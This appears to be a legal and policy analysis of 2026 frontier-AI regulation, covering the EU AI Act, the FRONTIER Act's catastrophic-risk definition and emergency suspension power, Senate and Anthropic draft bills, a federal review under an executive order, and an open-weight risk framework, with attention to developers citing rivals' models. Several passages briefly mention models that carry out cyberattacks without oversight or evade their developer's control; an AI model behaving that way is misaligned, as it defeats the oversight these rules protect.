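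Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it for refusing. The Commission can ask for extra safeguards against a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The rules granting these powers don't specify whether a rival's product should affect the decision.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signatories get a simpler way to show they comply, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

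### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported in July that they drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

The bill does not require approval before a release. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor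 licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

#### Two phrases about availability

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour by the model, such as giving "not publicly available" assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. A separate clause excludes the risk from information that people can get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model".

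Suppose an applicant's model and a rival's public chatbot give the same detailed help with a chemical weapon. The exclusion does not protect the applicant, because the rival's chatbot is a foundation model. But the applicant may argue that it does not need the exclusion. On this argument, the risk never met the definition, because the help is publicly available from the rival. The phrase about weapons does not restrict where the help comes from.

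This argument has some support in how American courts read statutes. When legislators put a limit in one clause and leave it out of another, courts often presume they did so on purpose. "Assistance" is also broader than "information", since it could include correcting a user's mistakes. Perhaps, then, Congress would have meant the two clauses to work differently.

The arguments against the applicant's reading are stronger. Courts also try not to read a law in a way that makes its words pointless. If a rival's chatbot could make help with weapons publicly available, the phrase "other than a foundation model" would have almost no effect on weapons, where it matters most. The applicant's reading also leads to an absurd result, because releasing the model to everyone would make its help publicly available and so remove the release's own risk from the definition. To avoid this, a court would have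 to read "not publicly available" as "not otherwise publicly available" and then decide which other sources count. The words "other than a foundation model" suggest that foundation models do not.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, makes the question harder. It adds the missing word "otherwise", describing the assistance as "not otherwise publicly available". But it also describes the exclusion as covering "publicly accessible information", without mentioning foundation models. Courts give such summaries much less weight than the text of a law, but an applicant could still quote this one.

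The House bill's exclusion closely follows the one in California's SB 53, but the conflict does not arise in the California law. SB 53's definition covers expert-level help with a weapon and mentions availability only in the exclusion, whereas the House bill mentions it twice.

Even if a court accepted the applicant's reading, an applicant would benefit only if a rival's model already gave the public the help in question. A forecast that a rival will release such a model would not be enough, and neither would a model that refuses such requests or serves only a few vetted partners. As with any availability claim, a rival's open-weight model would be the best example.

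The availability phrase also applies only to weapons assistance. The bill separately covers models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's or user's control. An applicant whose model might attack hospitals on its own could not avoid the cyberattack part of the definition by showing that a rival's model might do the same.

Congress could remove the doubt by adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the weapons phrase. The definition would then have one baseline for all weapons help, and developers could not excuse their models by citing each other's. Officials could still consider rivals' models later, when deciding whether stopping a particular model would prevent any harm.

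#### Weighing benefits against risk

The assessors would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. The bill refers to the model's own level of risk, which most naturally means its absolute risk, without subtracting the risk that rivals would create anyway.

An applicant may propose subtracting the harm that a rival's model would cause anyway, but a consistent comparison would also subtract the rival's benefits. Suppose a model brings $3 billion of benefits a year and has a 4% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Its expected loss is $4 billion a year, so it fails the test. If a rival already supplies 90% of the same benefits and 90% of the same risk, the model adds $0.3 billion of benefits and $0.4 billion of expected losses, so it still fails.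 But the bill does not forbid the applicant from comparing all $3 billion of benefits with only the $0.4 billion of added losses, in which case the model passes easily.

A model can also pass the test with a risk that the developer could cheaply reduce. If its benefits exceeded an expected loss of $2 billion, it would pass even if a simple safeguard could cut that loss to $0.1 billion. The bill does not tell assessors to add up the risk from several developers. The Commerce Department could address both problems in the minimum requirements it would have to write within 180 days. It could use the same rules to limit competitor clauses in developers' frameworks.

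Assessors would find it hard to check what an applicant said about a rival. They would have a right to see the applicant's records and systems, but could test only the public version of the rival's model. They would have some reason to be sceptical, because the Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence of any assessor that verified models that turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had warned of the problem. But the applicant would choose and pay its own assessor, and the bill gives assessors broad immunity from lawsuits.

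#### The emergency power

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary judgement. A final order would require a written finding based on facts and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time.

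The secretary could tailor these orders, for example by stopping public access but letting selected partners keep using the model, or by allowing access only with certain safeguards. An order would cover modified versions and, unless the secretary decided otherwise, later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. A foreign rival that had independently trained a model on the suspended model's outputs would probably be free to release it.

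A developer could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order. The secretary would then have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. This gives the government the main burden of proof, but the bill does not specify who must prove a claim about a rival. That may depend on which of the two disputed phrases applies. If public availability is part of the definition of a catastrophic risk, the secretary may have to show that the help was not publicly available. But if the developer relies on the separate exclusion, a court might expect the developer to prove that it applies, as courts often do with exceptions.

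A rival might arrive while an order was in force. The secretary would have to lift the order if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request. If the median wait for a rival were four months and the arrival rate constant, a rival would have a 23% chance of arriving within 45 days and a 54% chance of arriving within 135 days, the longest that a provisional and a final order could last together. Developers would therefore often be able to argue that the assistance had become publicly available.

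The secretary could avoid some of these disputes by publishing a method for comparing models before any emergency. Once the secretary had published a relevant method, the bill would require a technical assessment using it before a final order. The secretary could also issue orders against several domestic developers at once, but the bill provides no simple way to hold their models jointly, so the secretary would need to establish that each one presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

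Courts could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but they could not normally review a provisional order until a final one followed. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for that reason, as they might otherwise do after the Fable 5 case, but they might still be able to use them if they gave a different reason, such as foreign military use.

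#### Support, criticism and status

King, a think-tank researcher who supports the bill, likes that it leaves technical standards to specialists who can update them. He also expects competition to improve the quality of assessors. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had criticised the earlier draft, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

King admits that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid the strictest rules because it had little revenue. King also admits that the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, so a developer that found a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model that the rules didn't cover. Larger developers could cite that model in their own defence. King wants either revenue or spending to be enough to trigger the strictest rules,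 and wants officials to be able to lower the computing threshold.

The dispute over state laws has been more heated. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft proposed overriding some state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing the override. The July bill would override fewer kinds of law, but it would still stop states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

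The bill went to two House committees. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting it and might continue without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, which meets in January. If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

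### Other proposals in Congress

Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have discussed a more direct power to block releases in the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the senators' draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

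The senators had published no text by mid-September and had not agreed on how much power to give the government. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If so, the developer would have to supply the first evidence.

Much would then depend on the word "reasonable". A developer might argue that its safeguards are reasonable because they match its rivals'. In ordinary negligence cases, courts may consider common practice in an industry, but following it is not always a defence, because a whole industry can be careless. The senators could prevent developers from weakening their safeguards to match one another by stating that a rival's weak safeguards do not lower the standard. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government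 experts who verify and test models, and those experts could also compare rivals' models.

#### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

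The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, so the government would have to make its case before the suspension. This would protect developers from orders based on little evidence, but it could delay action in an emergency. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the department.

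None of the published accounts of the draft bill describes a rule about rivals. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the wording mirrors California's laws, so the draft may include SB 53's exclusion for public information. Even if the definition did not mention rivals, a judge with discretion over whether to suspend a model might also ask whether suspending it would prevent any harm.

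The draft would bar other federal agencies from halting a model and would override some state rules. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full power to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so the draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as strong.

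#### Mandatory testing and outright bans

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. Developers of the largest models would have to join an Energy Department programme and give it information about a model, including the weights on request. Releasing a model without taking part would cost at least $1 million a day.

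The department would test for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile countries. But the bill as introduced doesn't set a score that a model must reach before release. It would therefore give the government better evidence about claims regarding competitors, without specifying how to act on that evidence. The department could compare models from every large domestic developer, which an assessor hired by one developer could not do. Supporters of such testing want the government to find dangers before the public does. Testing would also delay releases and create a new target for thieves, since one agency might hold many companies' most valuable secrets.

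The Ban Superintelligence Act is one of several proposals for an outright ban. Under an unconditional ban, a developer could not defend itself by saying that someone else would build the system anyway. It could still use that argument to persuade legislators not to pass the ban, especially if foreign developers would remain free to continue.

Congress had passed none of these proposals, and no other federal AI law, when it left for the November elections. Those introduced as bills will lapse in January, along with the FRONTIER Act.

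### The unpublished federal review

The US government's existing voluntary review is based on Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order also provides for a government benchmark to show when a model has become dangerous. If officials also ran the benchmark on rivals' models, they could use it to test availability claims.

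Outsiders cannot tell whether they do. The administration has kept its detailed framework secret, and Conner noted in October that it was unclear even who had access to it. Just Security had already criticised the order for leaving important parts of the process undefined. A developer under review cannot learn from any public rule what baseline officials will use or what evidence about a rival would persuade them.

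The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An adviser quoted there said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen, because it depends on developers' cooperation. An American developer can point to an open Chinese model as proof that holding back its own would achieve nothing, even though officials may not have examined the Chinese model under the same process.

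Supporters of a voluntary system can say that it adapts quickly and avoids the delays of formal licensing. But the Center for American Progress considers it licensing in practice, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a different political camp, agrees. If these critics are right, developers face something like a licensing decision without the published test, deadlines and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

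### Scrutiny scaled to the frontier

Some proposals compare a model with its rivals to decide how closely to examine it, not whether to allow its release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI published in November 2026, compares an open-weight model with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them should get standard tests, and one well below them needs only simplified tests.

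The main reason is that skilled evaluators are scarce, so it would be wasteful to audit a small model as thoroughly as one with abilities nobody has seen before. The framework is also meant to avoid burdening the many open models that are far from the frontier. Z.ai has an interest in the result, because open-weight developers are usually several months behind the frontier and would mostly face the lighter requirements.

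The comparison can hide a large change in access. Suppose the best closed model can attack hospitals, but its developer offers it only to vetted partners. An open-weight model that only matched it would give everyone that ability for the first time, yet the framework's scale would assign it standard tests instead of the most intensive ones. A safer scale would compare the model with what the public can already use that has either no safeguards or only ones an attacker can remove.

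A model can also move down the scale without becoming any safer. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, a model that matches today's frontier would be about 14 points behind if its developer waited a year to release it, and might then qualify for lighter testing.

The framework limits this problem with red lines, which are fixed descriptions of unacceptable abilities. Under the framework, developers should suspend the release of any model that crosses one, however far behind the frontier it is. They should also test what a well-resourced attacker could get a model to do by retraining it, and set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. These rules are voluntary, so developers decide whether a model has crossed a line.

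EU law has a similar moving standard because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Its computing threshold keeps older models within the rules unless the Commission raises the threshold or accepts a developer's case for an exception. The FRONTIER Act uses computing power alone, which is easier to measure than distance from the frontier but a worse guide to danger. A regulator could combine these approaches by examining every model above a fixed level of dangerous ability and further testing those that exceed anything the public already has.

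In the table, "silent" means a text has no rule on the point, and "unpublished" or "not reported" means the public cannot yet know.

| Text and status in December 2026 | Who decides | Test | Treatment of rivals | Who must prove a competitor claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in California (in force), New York (from January 2027) and Illinois (enacted) | The developer | Its own published framework | California does not count foundation models as public sources of information | Nobody, since no official approves releases |
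| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force; Code voluntary) | The developer, though the Commission can intervene | Whether systemic risk is acceptable | Security exemption for models weaker than an open one; no such exemption for safety | The developer, if it seeks an exception |
| FRONTIER Act (in committee, under revision) | The developer, though the commerce secretary can suspend a model | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for suspension, the risk is imminent | Two phrases that conflict | Silent, though the secretary must justify an order |
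| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft (no text by mid-September) | The government, with a challenge in court | Duty of care | Unpublished | Unpublished, though developers may have to show reasonable steps |
| Anthropic's draft (circulated privately) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk | Not reported | Not reported, though the department must make the case for suspension |
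| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (not passed) | The developer, once it takes part in testing | Participation, with no required score | Silent | Silent |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 (in use) | Officially the developer | Unpublished | Leaves out open models; otherwise unpublished | Unpublished |
| Z.ai and Concordia AI framework (voluntary) | The developer | Red lines, with testing scaled to the frontier | Compares open models with the best closed ones | The developer assesses its own claim |
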